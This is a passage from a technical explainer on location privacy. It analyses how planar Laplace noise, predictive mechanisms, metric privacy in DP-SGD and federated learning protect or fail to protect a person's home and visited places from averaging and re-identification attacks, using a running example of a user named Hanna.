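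The difficulty is that no two places can now be more than 2R apart, because a route between them can pass through "no record" with a total length of 2R, and a detour must never be shorter than the direct distance. If R is 200 metres, any report is at most 4 times as likely with Hanna's record as without it, and at most 16 times as likely from one place as from any other in the city. Her flat and her workplace, six kilometres apart, would be almost as hard to distinguish as neighbouring streets. If the 20-kilometre city were divided into 314 equally likely squares of one square kilometre, an attacker who saw the report could name the right square at most about 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a blind guess.

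R would have to be at least 10 km to keep the ordinary distances across the city. A report could then be about 10³⁰ times as likely with Hanna's record as without it, which leaves her presence unprotected.

Input noise is also hard to use in practice for hiding whether someone took part. Every report that is possible with a record must also be possible without one, so phones with nothing to report would have to send invented locations. Someone who never installed the app cannot send any. A company can hide participation more easily by adding noise during training, where one person's contribution is small compared with everyone else's.

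## Repeated visits and whole traces

Input noise protects a café that Hanna visits once much better than the flat where she sleeps. If she spends eight hours in the flat each night, ten weeks of half-hourly records contain about 1,120 reports from the same address. Her phone draws fresh noise for each report, so an attacker who combines them can locate the flat far more accurately than from a single report.

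### How the limit weakens along a trace

A guarantee for a whole trace requires a way to measure the distance between two traces. Andrés and colleagues use the *maximum distance*, which is the largest distance between records in the same position in the two traces. If the phone adds independent noise with parameter ε_g to each of n records, the guarantee for the whole trace under this distance is nε_g, because the likelihoods of the separate reports multiply and their exponents add.

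Hanna's data contain at least ten records from the clinic. A single report is at most 1.41 times as likely if she was at the clinic as if she was at the gym 50 metres away, but ten reports together can be 32 times as likely. An employer who initially considered the two places equally likely could be up to 59% sure she was at the clinic after one report, and up to 97% sure after ten. The average gain is much smaller. With planar Laplace noise, the best guess is right about 55% of the time from one report and 65% from ten.

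The *summed distance* instead adds up the gaps between matching records. Under this distance, the parameter stays at ε_g for a trace of any length. This gives a better limit for a one-off visit, because moving a single record by 50 metres adds only 50 metres to the sum. The limit of 1.41 therefore still applies.

Hanna's home records, however, all depend on one address. Moving her home by 50 metres moves all 1,120 of them, for a summed distance of 56 km. The likelihood ratio can then exceed 10¹⁶⁸, which is no protection. The maximum distance gives the same limit for these records.

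To protect 100 reports of her home as strongly as a single report, the phone would have to use ε_g/100 for each one. Planar Laplace noise would then move each report an average of 29 km, in a city 20 km across.

### Averaging the noise away

The simplest way to exploit the repetition is to average the reports, an attack that Mukherjee and Lokam analyse. Averaging n reports of one place divides the error by √n. The next table shows the effect on Hanna's data, with the running value of ε_g.

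| Reports averaged | Where Hanna's data would supply them | Root-mean-square error | Chance that the average is within 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single visit | 353 m | 4.8% |
| 10 | Ten weekly clinic visits | 112 m | about 19% |
| 100 | About six nights at home | 35 m | about 86% |
| 1,000 | About nine weeks of nights at home | 11 m | practically 100% |

The last row overstates the attacker's accuracy, because satellite positioning has errors of its own, especially indoors. But an attacker can do better than a plain average by using the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, which is the most likely true position. With 100 reports, its error is about 29 metres.

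Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati (2013), in *A Predictive Differentially-Private Mechanism for Mobility Traces*, describe the extreme case of a user who never moves. The user's reported locations cluster around the true location and eventually reveal it completely.

### How training can do the averaging

A customer who can only query the company's model never sees the noisy reports, but training can combine them, and the model's answers can reflect the result. This is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result.

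Suppose the model takes a user identifier and predicts the next square on a map. Hanna's noise is different every half hour, and nothing in the input predicts it. For her identifier at 3 a.m., the best the model can do is score each square by how often her noisy reports fell there. The scores form a cloud around her flat, and an attacker can estimate the cloud's centre by averaging the centres of the squares, weighted by their scores. If the model has fitted her records closely and the squares are small compared with the noise, the result is close to the average of the reports themselves. A model that predicts coordinates and trains on squared error does the averaging directly, because the mean minimises squared error.

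A real model would probably be less precise. It shares most of its weights among all users, which pulls Hanna's predictions towards common patterns, and the company may return only the top few squares. If reports carried no user identifier, hers would mix with her neighbours', and the result might describe the street instead of the flat. Kouam and colleagues found that models memorise people with regular habits most strongly, and these people also supply the most reports of the same places.

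The post-processing rule still holds, so the model cannot reveal more than all the noisy reports together, but this is a very weak limit on what it can reveal about someone's home.

### Recovering frequent places from noisy traces

*Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (Primault, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) tested how well an attacker who holds the noisy reports can find the places a person visits often. The study used a month of traces from 536 San Francisco taxis and longer traces from 61 people in the GeoLife dataset. It defined a frequent place as an area up to 250 metres wide where someone had stayed at least twice for an hour or more, which gave about two places per taxi driver and four per GeoLife user.

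They then added independent planar Laplace noise to every record and searched the noisy traces with the same clustering program, allowing wider clusters to make up for the noise. The program averages the reports in each cluster by taking the cluster's centre. One of their three settings, which they classed as weak privacy, is the running example.

| ε_g per metre | Average shift | Frequent places matched (taxis / GeoLife) | Users re-identified (taxis / GeoLife) |
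|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00693 | 288 m | 73% / 72% | 10% / 90% |
| 0.00358 | 559 m | 72% / 71% | 8% / 83% |
| 0.00139 | 1,439 m | 71% / 61% | 6% / 63% |

The match rates are less informative than they look. Primault and colleagues paired each recovered place with the nearest real one, however far away it was. They also used the real places to choose the cluster width, aiming for a match rate of at least 70%. An attacker could not choose the width this way.

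The distances between recovered and real places are better evidence than the match rate, which hardly changed as noise increased. At the running value of ε_g, about 80% of the recovered places lay within 200 metres of a real one in both datasets. With the strongest noise, the share fell to 25% for the taxis and 20% for GeoLife, so more noise did protect exact places.

To re-identify users, the attacker compared each anonymous set of noisy places with every known user's real places and chose the closest match. Taxi drivers were hard to tell apart because they share places such as the airport and the company car park, whereas GeoLife users mostly had different homes and workplaces. The attacker chose among only 61 people, using real places from the same period as the noisy ones, so the 90% figure would probably be lower in a large population. The GeoLife traces were also far denser, with more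 than 480 records on each day included, compared with Hanna's 48.

Héon, Sheatsley and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Geolocation Privacy Mechanisms*, tested how reporting frequency affects this attack. They used the same range of ε_g on four datasets, two with frequent reports and two with occasional check-ins. They also thinned the taxi data so that reports were at least 1, 10, 30 or 60 minutes apart.

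When the attacker did not try to remove the planar Laplace noise, the search matched about 20% of frequent places if reports were frequent and 45% to 50% if they were sparse. The lower rate means that the attacker found fewer places under frequent reporting, although Héon and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the noise protects less in that case. A second test, in which the attacker first smoothed each trace by averaging every report with its neighbours in time, supports their conclusion better. The match rate then reached about 90% for the most frequent reports and 60% for the sparsest. These rates have the same weakness as those of Primault and colleagues, since a match could be any distance away.

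A sliding average combines only reports made close together in time, whereas a model with Hanna's identifier could pool all her nights at home. Sparse reporting may therefore protect her less than the 60% figure suggests.

Mendes and colleagues conclude, more reassuringly, that occasional reports can be treated as independent. They varied the interval between GeoLife reports from eight minutes to about fifteen days and found that attacks on individual locations worked about equally well throughout. An attack that fitted taxi traces to the road network weakened as reports became sparser.

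That conclusion may hold for following someone's movements, but a home stays in the same place between reports. Even one report a week gives an attacker 100 observations of it in two years. The GeoLife test also divided Beijing into squares two kilometres wide, which is too wide to show an error shrinking from 353 metres to 35. In a separate test on taxi data, Mendes and colleagues found that the attacker's error fell in proportion to the width of the squares, and they suggest that an attacker with enough computing power could defeat the noise.

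### One fixed noisy point per place

The simplest way to prevent averaging is to draw the noise once for each place and reuse it. An earlier method did this only while the user stayed nearby and then discarded the noisy point, so a daily commuter would still send a new noisy home location every evening. In the method by Héon and colleagues, the phone stores each real location with its noisy version and sends that same noisy version whenever the user comes within 200 metres of the real location.

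An attacker learns no more about the position of Hanna's home from 1,120 identical reports than from a single report. The root-mean-square error stays at 353 metres, and a model trained on the reports can learn only the false address. But about 5% of users would permanently have a false address within 50 metres of their real home.

The false home is also a stable label for Hanna. It shows which nights she spent at home. Her false home and false workplace together could single her out in any other dataset that contains the same noisy points. Someone who connects the pair to her name once can recognise her from then on.

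Reusing an old point also breaks the formal guarantee for a trace. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that a repeated point reveals that the user has not moved, whereas the guarantee requires nearby locations to produce similar reports. If a phone reuses the old point whenever it is within 200 metres of its only stored location, it always repeats that point at 199 metres and draws a new one at 201 metres. An observer can tell these two positions apart with certainty, so no finite ε_g covers the sequence of reports.

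### Predicting the next report

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues fix this problem by randomising the decision to reuse a point as well. Their *predictive mechanism* predicts a suitable report from those the phone has already sent, then tests whether it lies close enough to the true location. The test adds random noise to the threshold so that nearby locations pass with similar probability. If the prediction passes, the phone sends it, and only the test uses some of the total privacy budget. If it fails, the phone sends a new noisy point, and both the test and the new point use some of the budget.

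In their experiments, the guess was the last report. They allowed each user a total parameter of ln(10) per 100 metres for a day of about 30 searches. Independent noise would have to divide this budget equally, shifting each report by about 2.6 km on average. On GeoLife, the predictive mechanism reduced the average error by 500 to 700 metres for the same budget. When they instead required an error of 3 km or less for 90% of reports, independent noise could cover about 17 searches and the predictive mechanism 24. Skipping the test when little time had passed since the last report let the predictive mechanism cover as many as 50.

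The method helps only if movements are predictable enough. In the paper's setup, at least 46% of guesses had to succeed to make up for the privacy budget used by the tests. Independent noise worked better for taxi users who mostly waited an hour between searches.

The budget also runs out. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest renewing it each day, but say they have no formal guarantee for this. They argue that a person's routine varies enough from day today, with a later start for work or a different road, to make it hard to locate them at a precise moment. That variation doesn't protect a home, which is in the same place every night. After ten weeks of daily renewals, an attacker could average at least seventy independent reports of Hanna's flat, which would cut the error to about an eighth.

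### Noise that follows roads and routines

Other methods adjust the noise to how people move. Héon and colleagues tested one, *adaptive geo-indistinguishability*, which uses recent reports to estimate where an attacker would expect the next report to be, and adds more noise if that estimate is too accurate. It often withstood the sliding average better than the other methods, but they note that it does not hide frequently visited places well.

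*Location Privacy Protection through Road Network Adaptability and User Mobility Prediction* (Santos, Cunha and Vilela, University of Porto) combines mobility prediction with noise that follows the road network. Planar Laplace noise can place a driver's reported location in a river, which makes the service less useful and may help an attacker discard impossible positions. The paper's noise depends on distances along roads, and the reported location is always on a road.

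A neural network predicts the user's next five positions, 30 seconds apart. In one version of the method, the phone adds more noise where the prediction is more certain. In the other, the phone checks whether the predicted positions are close together and, if they are, blurs their centre once and sends the blurred point for all five.

Santos and colleagues tested both versions on GeoLife, with ε_g values from 0.008 to 0.128 per metre, all of which give weaker privacy than the running example. At 0.008, the attacker's median error was about 200 metres under the version that groups positions, twice the error under the older method that reuses a point while the user stays nearby. However, the grouping version's reported locations were also less accurate. At 0.128, its privacy advantage had practically disappeared.

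Their attacker estimates each position separately, and they leave attacks on whole traces to future work. A group of five positions covers only two and a half minutes, so over eight hours at home the phone would still send nearly 200 separately blurred points, which an attacker could average.

### Noise for the whole trace

Andrés and colleagues suggested early on that adding noise to a whole set of locations at once might work better than adding it to each one separately. The simplest version moves the entire trace by one random shift. An attacker cannot average away a single shift, but it leaves the shape of the trace intact. The distance and direction from Hanna's flat to the laundry would be exact, and an attacker could slide the trace across a map until it fitted the streets. Mishra and colleagues identified Nagoya from a dataset that had only relative coordinates. Using a new shift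 every day would not hide the shape any better, and averaging the flat's reported positions over seventy days would locate it to within about 42 metres.

Noise that also hides the shape has to be much larger. One general method draws a random direction in the space of all the coordinates and then a random length. *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level via the Earth Mover's Distance* (Imola, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2024) uses it for other purposes. For 100 records under the maximum distance, with the running ε_g for the whole trace, this method moves each record by 19 km on average. Independent noise with the same guarantee moves each record by 29 km on average, so correlating the noise reduces the average displacement by only about a third.

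Imola and colleagues instead change the guarantee to compare two people's data by *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance by which one set of locations has to move to become the other. Moving Hanna's ten clinic records by 50 metres changes her 3,360 records by an average of 15 centimetres, while moving her home by 50 metres changes them by about 17 metres. The guarantee is therefore about 110 times stricter for the clinic than for her home. Imola and colleagues argue that one unusual visit, for example to a hospital, is often more sensitive than a routine, but a home address is both routine and sensitive.

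Under this distance, independent noise on m records still weakens the guarantee by a factor of m. Imola and colleagues prove that shuffling the noisy records into a random order can reduce this factor to roughly √m, because an observer no longer knows which report came from which record. The proof requires fairly strong noise. For Hanna's 3,360 records and a δ of 10⁻⁵, the exponent between the two most distant points on the map must be below about 2.3. In the running example, the exponent across the city is 139, and reducing it to 2.3 would require noise that shifts each record by about 17 km on average.

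Shuffling everyone's records together relaxes the condition, but it also removes the identifiers. The company could still map busy areas from the shuffled records, but it could not train a next-location model on them, because such a model has to learn which place follows which.

### Capping the records from each user

The company can also limit n directly by capping the number of records each phone sends. Imola and colleagues sample a fixed number from each user so that the same guarantee covers people with different amounts of data. In their method, the sampling provides no privacy by itself, but it stops one person from contributing a large share of the dataset.

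With independent noise, a cap protects rarely visited places better than frequently visited ones. If Hanna's phone sends 100 records chosen at random from the ten weeks, about 33 come from her flat, and averaging them locates it with an error of 61 metres. Most likely none comes from the clinic. The cap also has to apply on the phone. If the company collects every record and discards the surplus before training, the model has fewer to average, but anyone who steals the database has them all.

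Random sampling also breaks up the sequences that a next-location model learns from. Keeping whole days preserves them, but a single day contains 16 reports from the flat, enough to locate it to within about 88 metres. User-level DP-SGD avoids this trade-off by limiting Hanna's total influence on each training step, however many records she contributes. However, the company then has to hold her exact trace.

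## Metric privacy inside the training algorithm

User-level DP-SGD limits how much one person can influence a model, but it treats a move of 50 metres the same as a move across the city. A company that already holds exact traces could still add noise during training but make the guarantee depend on distance in metres. The amount of noise would depend on how much the gradient changes when a record moves a short distance. This is *central* metric privacy because a trusted trainer has the true locations.

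### Noise scaled to a small move

Mukherjee and Lokam describe how to do this in an appendix. They call a function f of the training data *input Lipschitz* if, for any two datasets D and D′:

‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ ≤ L_input · d(D, D′)

L_input is the most the output can change per metre of movement in the data. For the average position of 1,000 people, L_input is 0.001, because moving one person by 50 metres moves the average by 5 centimetres.

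The trainer then adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the output, with standard deviation s:

s ≥ c · L_input / ε_g

According to their Proposition 31, changing D to D′ multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^(ε_g · d), apart from a small additive term δ. The constant c depends on δ.

The proposition needs a correction. It requires only c² > ln(1.25/δ) and is stated for any distance. The textbook theorem behind it requires c² > 2 ln(1.25/δ) and an exponent below 1. In an exact calculation with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵, the smaller constant gives a true δ nearly four times the stated value at an exponent of 1. With the textbook constant and the running ε_g, the guarantee holds up to about 1.2 km, but for Hanna's flat and workplace, six kilometres apart, the true δ is about 0.25.

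This happens because the privacy loss from Gaussian noise grows with the square of the distance, while the exponent in metric privacy grows only in proportion to the distance. It matters little in practice, since at 1.2 km the guarantee already allows a likelihood ratio of more than 3,000.

Metric privacy can protect short moves with much less noise than standard differential privacy. With the textbook constant, protecting the average position of 1,000 people at the running ε_g takes noise of about 70 centimetres along each axis. Standard differential privacy with ε just under 1 takes about 97 metres, because it has to cover a move across the whole 20-kilometre city.

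Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, study what happens when a company cleans its data before private training, such as by filling in missing values with an average. Changing one record then shifts many others slightly, so they measure the distance between two datasets by adding up the distances between all matching records. Under their definition, the privacy loss can grow with the square of this total. Their analysis of noisy gradient descent also requires the gradient to change by a limited amount per unit of distance.

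### What DP-SGD already guarantees

Mukherjee and Lokam conclude that DP-SGD "inherently incorporates metric differential privacy" because it already adds Gaussian noise to gradients. This holds only if the gradients are Lipschitz in the input, and the guarantee is useful only if the Lipschitz constant, L_input, is small.

With a clipping limit of C, replacing one training example with another changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2C. Clipping also never moves two gradients further apart. If a record appears in one example, moving it by a distance d therefore changes the sum at each step by at most:

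min(L_input · d, 2C)

The two limits are equal at d = 2C/L_input. The metric guarantee is tighter below that distance, and the standard one is tighter above it. The formulas of Hu and colleagues give the same crossover when a bound on the gradient's length replaces C. If noise is added to the locations themselves, the limit keeps growing with distance.

Mukherjee and Lokam prove a second result for a simpler method that uses each record once, in order, and releases only the final model. Noise from later steps helps hide earlier records, so a record with 1,000 steps still to come needs about a thousandth of the noise variance that the last record needs. However, the proof requires a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

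Whether the metric guarantee helps Hanna depends on how the model represents places. The next two examples are calculations based on how such models train, not published results.

### Places as separate tokens

Most next-location models treat each place as a token, like a word in a language model, with its own learned vector. Suppose a model gives the clinic a probability of 20%, the gym 50 metres away 30%, and a shop 15 km away 50%. With the usual training loss, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability of each place, minus 1 for the correct place:

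| Correct next place | Entry for the clinic | Entry for the gym | Entry for the distant shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gym | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Distant shop | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Changing the correct answer from the clinic to the gym changes two entries by 1, so the gradient moves by √2, or about 1.41. Changing it to the shop 15 km away moves the gradient by the same amount. The gradient for the last layer's weights changes by this amount multiplied by the length of the model's internal representation of Hanna's recent movements.

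The same thing happens at the input. A visit to the clinic produces a gradient for the clinic's vector, and a visit to the gym produces one for the gym's vector. These vectors are separate sets of weights, however close the two buildings are. Training may eventually give neighbouring places similar vectors, but their gradients stay separate, and the guarantee has to hold from the first step.

A finite list of places has a finite L_input, but the closest pair of places determines its size. If two shops are 5 metres apart and the internal representation has length 1, L_input is at least 0.28 per metre. With C = 1, beyond about 7 metres the metric guarantee is then no better than the clipping limit. With grid squares, a one-metre move can cross a border and change the token, so no finite L_input covers the underlying coordinates.

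For these models, the claim that DP-SGD satisfies a metric guarantee is therefore either false or almost useless. Clipping and noise give the clinic and the gym the same protection as any other two places, and the distance between them on the map has almost no effect on that protection.

### Places as coordinates

Now suppose that the model takes a position x and predicts the next position as Wx, where W is a small table of weights. Coordinates are in units of 10 km from the city centre, so every position has length at most 1. If the true next position is y and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is:

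(Wx − y)xᵀ

Moving y by 50 metres, or 0.005 units, changes the gradient by at most 0.005. With C = 1, clipping alone limits the change to 2, which is 400 times larger.

To see what this means for an attacker, take the DP-SGD settings from the earlier example of privacy accounting: noise of four times the clipping limit, groups of 1% of the data and 10,000 steps. Suppose the record appears in one training example, and the attacker considers two positions equally likely. Using a normal approximation, the attacker's best chance of choosing correctly is:

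| Positions to tell apart | Limit from clipping alone | Limit using distance | One noisy report at the running ε_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and gym, 50 m apart | about 60% | 50.02% | 55% |
| Flat and workplace, 6 km apart | about 60% | 53% | practically 100% |

Adding noise during training can protect both pairs better than adding it on the phone, because one record is a small part of each gradient sum. But Hanna then has to trust the company with her exact location.

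The example is favourable because the record is only the answer, not the input. Moving the input x changes the gradient by up to 2‖W‖ + 1 times the distance moved, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a position. If training can push ‖W‖ up to 10, L_input rises from 1 to 21. The trainer therefore has to cap the weights to get a fixed L_input for the guarantee. This is harder in a deep network because the effects of successive layers multiply.

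Predicting coordinates also has a practical drawback. If Hanna goes either home or to the clinic after work, training with squared error pushes the model towards predicting a point between them. Developers could use coordinates as input and still predict named places, but changing the correct answer to a place 50 metres away would then have the full effect of changing a token.

A possible compromise is to spread each correct answer over nearby places. If a clinic visit counted as 52% clinic and 48% gym, and a gym visit as the reverse, replacing one with the other would move the output gradient by 0.057 instead of 1.41, but the model would become much worse at telling the two apart.

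### Distances between people's data

*FedXDS* (2026) applies the same principle to images. It measures the greatest change in a function's output per unit of Euclidean distance between two images, and scales Gaussian noise to that change. The distance is between the data themselves, as it would be on a map, but is measured in pixel brightness.

For whole traces, the closest match is the earth mover's distance that Imola and colleagues use to compare two people's data. This distance can be expressed in metres. However, their methods answer certain numerical queries and estimate how common each value is, rather than training a model with gradients.

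The idea could extend to some training methods, such as one where each record produces one gradient and the trainer averages all of Hanna's gradients before clipping. If each gradient changes by at most L_input per metre, the average changes by at most L_input times the earth mover's distance. This bound would be far smaller for moving her ten clinic records than for moving her home records by the same distance.

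This argument does not quite apply to next-location models, because each training example combines many records in a particular order. Earth mover's distance does not depend on order, so two traces with the same places in a different order have a distance of zero but can produce different gradients. A guarantee for such a model would need a distance that accounts for order.

### Distances between gradients

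Most other work on metric privacy in training measures distance between gradients or weights computed from the data. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) points out that a value of ε must be stated with both the distance used and its scale.

Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Directional Noise to Deep Learning*, measure the angle between gradients. Ordinary Gaussian noise can push a gradient in any direction, including away from a better model. Their method scales each gradient to length 1 and replaces it with a random direction, chosen so that directions close to the original are more likely. The random choice follows the von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density at a direction y is proportional to:

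e^(κ · xᵀy)

Here x is the true direction, and a larger κ keeps the result closer to it. The method satisfies metric privacy for both the angle and the straight-line distance between gradients. Two gradients of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the method also gives standard differential privacy, without a δ.

None of this can be converted into metres. Scaling gradients to length 1 can even stop nearby positions from producing similar gradients, as they do when the model predicts coordinates. Suppose the model predicts a point 10 metres east of Hanna's true next position. If that position moves 20 metres east, the error reverses, and so does the gradient. Clipping leaves both gradients short and therefore close together, but scaling them to length 1 puts them as far apart as two gradients of that length can be.

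Faustini and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that directional noise generally balanced accuracy and resistance to attacks better than Gaussian noise. Later work applies directional noise to language models. *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025) uses it in training. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) uses it when two parties train different parts of a model, and keeps the original length of each gradient. Both still measure angles, so neither shows how well such noise would hide a location.

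### Distances between models

In *federated learning*, each phone or organisation trains on its own data and sends only an updated model to a server. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to those updates. It extends planar Laplace noise from the two coordinates of a map to the n weights of a model, and measures the distance between two models as the straight-line distance between their weights. People with similar models become hard to distinguish, while the server can still group them and train a separate model for each group.

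The average length of this noise grows with n. Galli and colleagues set that average to ν times the length of each participant's update, so the exponent is n/ν for two models separated by the length of the update. On hospital charges, with ν = 5, the median total exponent was between 5 and 6. For an image model with 206,590 weights, even ν = 10 gives an exponent of more than 20,000 for a single update, and accuracy fell from 83% to 69%. They accept that an exponent this large provides no meaningful formal guarantee, although a reconstruction attack already failed at ν = 1, with no loss of accuracy.

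Another weakness is that the participant's own update determines the noise level, so the amount of noise depends on private data. The formal guarantee for a fixed ε does not cover that dependence.

Distance between models also does not reliably indicate distance on the map. Hanna and her next-door neighbour could have very different models because they work different shifts. Moving Hanna's flat by 50 metres could change her model a little or a lot, depending on how the model represents places.

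*Metric-privacy-inspired noise calibration in federated learning* (Sáinz-Pardo Díaz, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2026) uses medical images and examines a different attack, in which one participant tries to discover whether another took part. Its results suggest that this kind of noise can give a more accurate model than standard differential privacy, with similar protection against that attack. The attack doesn't test how precisely anyone can locate a record.

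### Bayes' capacity as a common scale

Comparing values of ε can mislead because so many distances are in use. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of putting directional and Gaussian noise on a common scale.

They first converted both into the ε and δ of standard differential privacy. For their model of 13,700 weights, a κ of 75 corresponded to an ε of 0.49. At that ε, the model trained with Gaussian noise classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 33% for directional noise. However, directional noise protected the images better, so the same ε described very different risks. At an ε of 173, by a standard measure of image similarity, an attack on the model with Gaussian noise recovered digits about as well as with no protection, while directional noise still blocked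 the attack almost completely.

Their second scale is *Bayes' capacity*, which an earlier paper, *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (2024), had applied to the same kind of attack. For a mechanism that turns a secret x into an output y, it is:

capacity = Σ over y of max over x of Pr[y given x]

For continuous outputs, an integral of densities replaces the sum. If all secrets are equally likely, capacity is the factor by which seeing the output raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. A capacity of 1 means nothing leaks, and the maximum is the number of possible secrets. Capacity is also an upper bound on the gain for attackers who have other prior beliefs or who would accept an approximate guess. In the experiments, capacity predicted reconstruction error much better than ε did.

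Capacity is also a way to compare noise on a map with standard differential privacy. The figures below are new calculations from the definition, and they assume that δ is zero and that replacing a location counts as one change. The last two columns show the highest capacity the guarantee allows.

| Possible locations | One planar Laplace report, running ε_g | Standard limit, ε = 1 | Standard limit, ε = 5 |
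|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or gym, 50 m apart | 1.10 | 1.46 | 1.99 |
| Flat or workplace, 6 km apart | practically 2 | 1.46 | 1.99 |
| Any point in a round city 20 km across | about 2,470 | 2.7 | 148 |

The ranking depends on what the attacker already knows. Planar Laplace noise does best for the clinic and the gym, and worst when Hanna could be anywhere in the city. The figure of 2,470 multiplies a tiny chance, so the attacker would still usually miss her exact address. Capacity puts different guarantees on one scale, but only after someone specifies the possible secrets.

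Biswas and colleagues calculate capacity for gradients rather than places, and assume that the attacker sees an individual noisy update, as a federated server would. An attacker with only the finished model has less information. The formula also covers every gradient that might need to be hidden, while changing the location in one record can produce only some of them. For a next-location model, the formula could therefore greatly overstate what an attacker can learn about where Hanna was.

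## Measured protection and the loss of accuracy

Formal limits cover the worst case, but a company choosing a defence also needs to know how well it stops a working attack and how much it reduces accuracy. Cai and colleagues measured both by testing several defences against their own attacks, using the GETNext recommender and the Foursquare check-ins. Without a defence, the model's top ten suggestions included the correct next place 71% of the time.

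### Private training on check-ins

Training the same model with DP-SGD, at ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, cut that figure to 4.97%. Ten random guesses among the 4,556 places would include the right one 0.2% of the time, so the model had learned something, but perhaps little more than which places are popular.

Cai and colleagues blame the size of the task. The model has to choose among thousands of places, and the same recent visits can lead different users to different next places, so it has to learn each user's habits from that user's small amount of data.

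A rough calculation shows how badly noise affects this kind of learning. The study gives the noise as:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 0.76

Suppose Hanna is an average user in this dataset, with about 13 of the 14,160 daily trajectories used for training. The model keeps a separate list of numbers for her identifier and learns about her only from her own examples. In one pass through the data, those examples can move each of her numbers by at most 13 clipping limits in total. But DP-SGD adds noise to her numbers at every step, including steps that don't use her data. With the study's default groups of 32 examples, a pass has about 440 steps, and the accumulated noise in each number has a standard deviation of 16 clipping limits. More passes help because her examples keep moving the numbers in similar directions while the noise partly cancels, but each pass also weakens the privacy guarantee.

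Larger groups would probably have helped too. With 1,000 examples per group, a pass has only 14 steps, and the same σ would leave accumulated noise of about 3 times the clipping limit. Each example would take part in a larger share of the steps, so σ would have to rise to keep the same ε, but developers often still gain accuracy by using larger groups. The 4.97% result therefore shows that a simple application of DP-SGD can ruin a recommender, but it doesn't show that every version would.

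The guarantee was also weak given how much accuracy was lost. At ε = 5, an attacker could in principle be right 99.3% of the time about whether a trajectory was in the data. A δ of 0.001 would allow a procedure that published 14 of the 14,160 trajectories in full. If each trajectory counts as one unit, the ε for all 13 of Hanna's trajectories together is 65. The noise formula is for a single noisy release, so it does not by itself account for thousands of training steps.

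*Differentially-private next-location prediction with neural networks* (Ahuja, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2020) describes a private training method designed for movement data. It aims to protect all of a user's data, which would include Hanna's whole trace. Cai and colleagues did not test their later attacks on this method.

The network in *In Search of Lost Utility* avoids the problem with Hanna's numbers because it has no user identifier. It predicts the next step of a trip from the current location, the destination and the time, so data from many people can shape each of its weights. The attack on a user's most visited place needs an identifier to query, so it would not work on this network. However, the network cannot learn that Hanna, unlike her neighbours, turns left at the tram stop.

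### Protecting only the most visited place

Cai and colleagues argue that DP-SGD wastes protection by treating all records alike, when a user may care only about a few, such as those from home. They therefore tried two defences that protect selected information. Against the attack on the most visited place, both protected that one place for each user.

One of them, called JFT, trains in two phases. The company first masks the sensitive places and trains the model normally, then fine-tunes it on the full data with DP-SGD. Cai and colleagues used an ε of 1 or 5 for the second phase. Most of the learning happens without noise, which preserves accuracy, but the formal guarantee covers only what the company masked.

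The other defence used geo-indistinguishability, with an ε_g of 0.01 or 0.05. It replaced each user's most visited place with a nearby one and then trained the model normally.

Both defences cut the attack's success rate from 30% to about 1% and reduced accuracy by about 10%. JFT was slightly more accurate. Two ordinary ways of limiting overfitting, penalising large weights and stopping training after 5 passes instead of 200, gave less protection.

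In a second version of the test, the defences covered the most visited places of a random 30% of users. This protected those users well, with almost no loss of accuracy. The attack's overall success rate stayed high, as expected with 70% of users unprotected. If those users were as exposed as before, the attack would still work on about 21% of all users.

Both versions differ from a phone that blurs every record. Hanna's clinic is not her most visited place, so all her Thursday visits there would enter the training data unchanged. Choosing which place to replace also requires her exact trace. Her phone could make that choice, but in an ordinary deployment the company would.

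The 10% loss is also a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall if every visit were blurred. In the earlier trial with ten users, the most visited places made up 18.7% of the data. A model that has learned the wrong place as a user's favourite will get many of those visits wrong, so part of the accuracy loss comes from the same errors that count as protection. Blurring the remaining visits would add further errors.

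### What the 1% measures

The attack counts as successful only if it identifies the exact place. If the company changes the recorded location of Hanna's favourite café to the bakery next door before training, and the attacker then extracts the bakery, the attack counts as a failure.

How much the guarantee contributed depends on ε_g, which Cai and colleagues give without a unit. Per metre is the natural reading, because their definition multiplies ε_g by distance and they use it with a radius of 400 metres. It also matches the values of 0.008 to 0.128 that Santos and colleagues use with errors in metres. If the unit were per kilometre, the average shift would be at least 40 km, and the replacement places could not be nearby.

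The next table shows the effect of planar Laplace noise at each setting. The last column assumes that all 4,556 places are spread evenly over Manhattan, about 114 metres apart, and that a program moves each noisy point to the nearest place. The figures are new calculations, not results from the study.

| ε_g per metre | Average shift | Largest likelihood factor at 400 m | Noisy point within 50 m | Noisy point within 400 m | Nearest place is the original |
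|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0069 (running example) | 288 m | 16 | 4.8% | 76% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 200 m | 55 | 9% | 91% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 40 m | 485 million | 71% | practically 100% | 82% |

The factors of 55 and 485 million are e⁴ and e²⁰. An attacker who considered two places 400 metres apart equally likely could become 98% sure of one at the first setting and practically certain at the second. Guarantees this loose cannot explain a fall in the success rate from 30% to 1%.

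The last column makes the result harder to explain. If the program had drawn one noisy point for each favourite place and moved it to the nearest place, the original would often have come back, and the attack should still have worked on about 25% of users at 0.05 and about 4% at 0.01. These figures are rough because real places cluster, but a success rate near 1% suggests that the replacement procedure rarely or never kept the original place.

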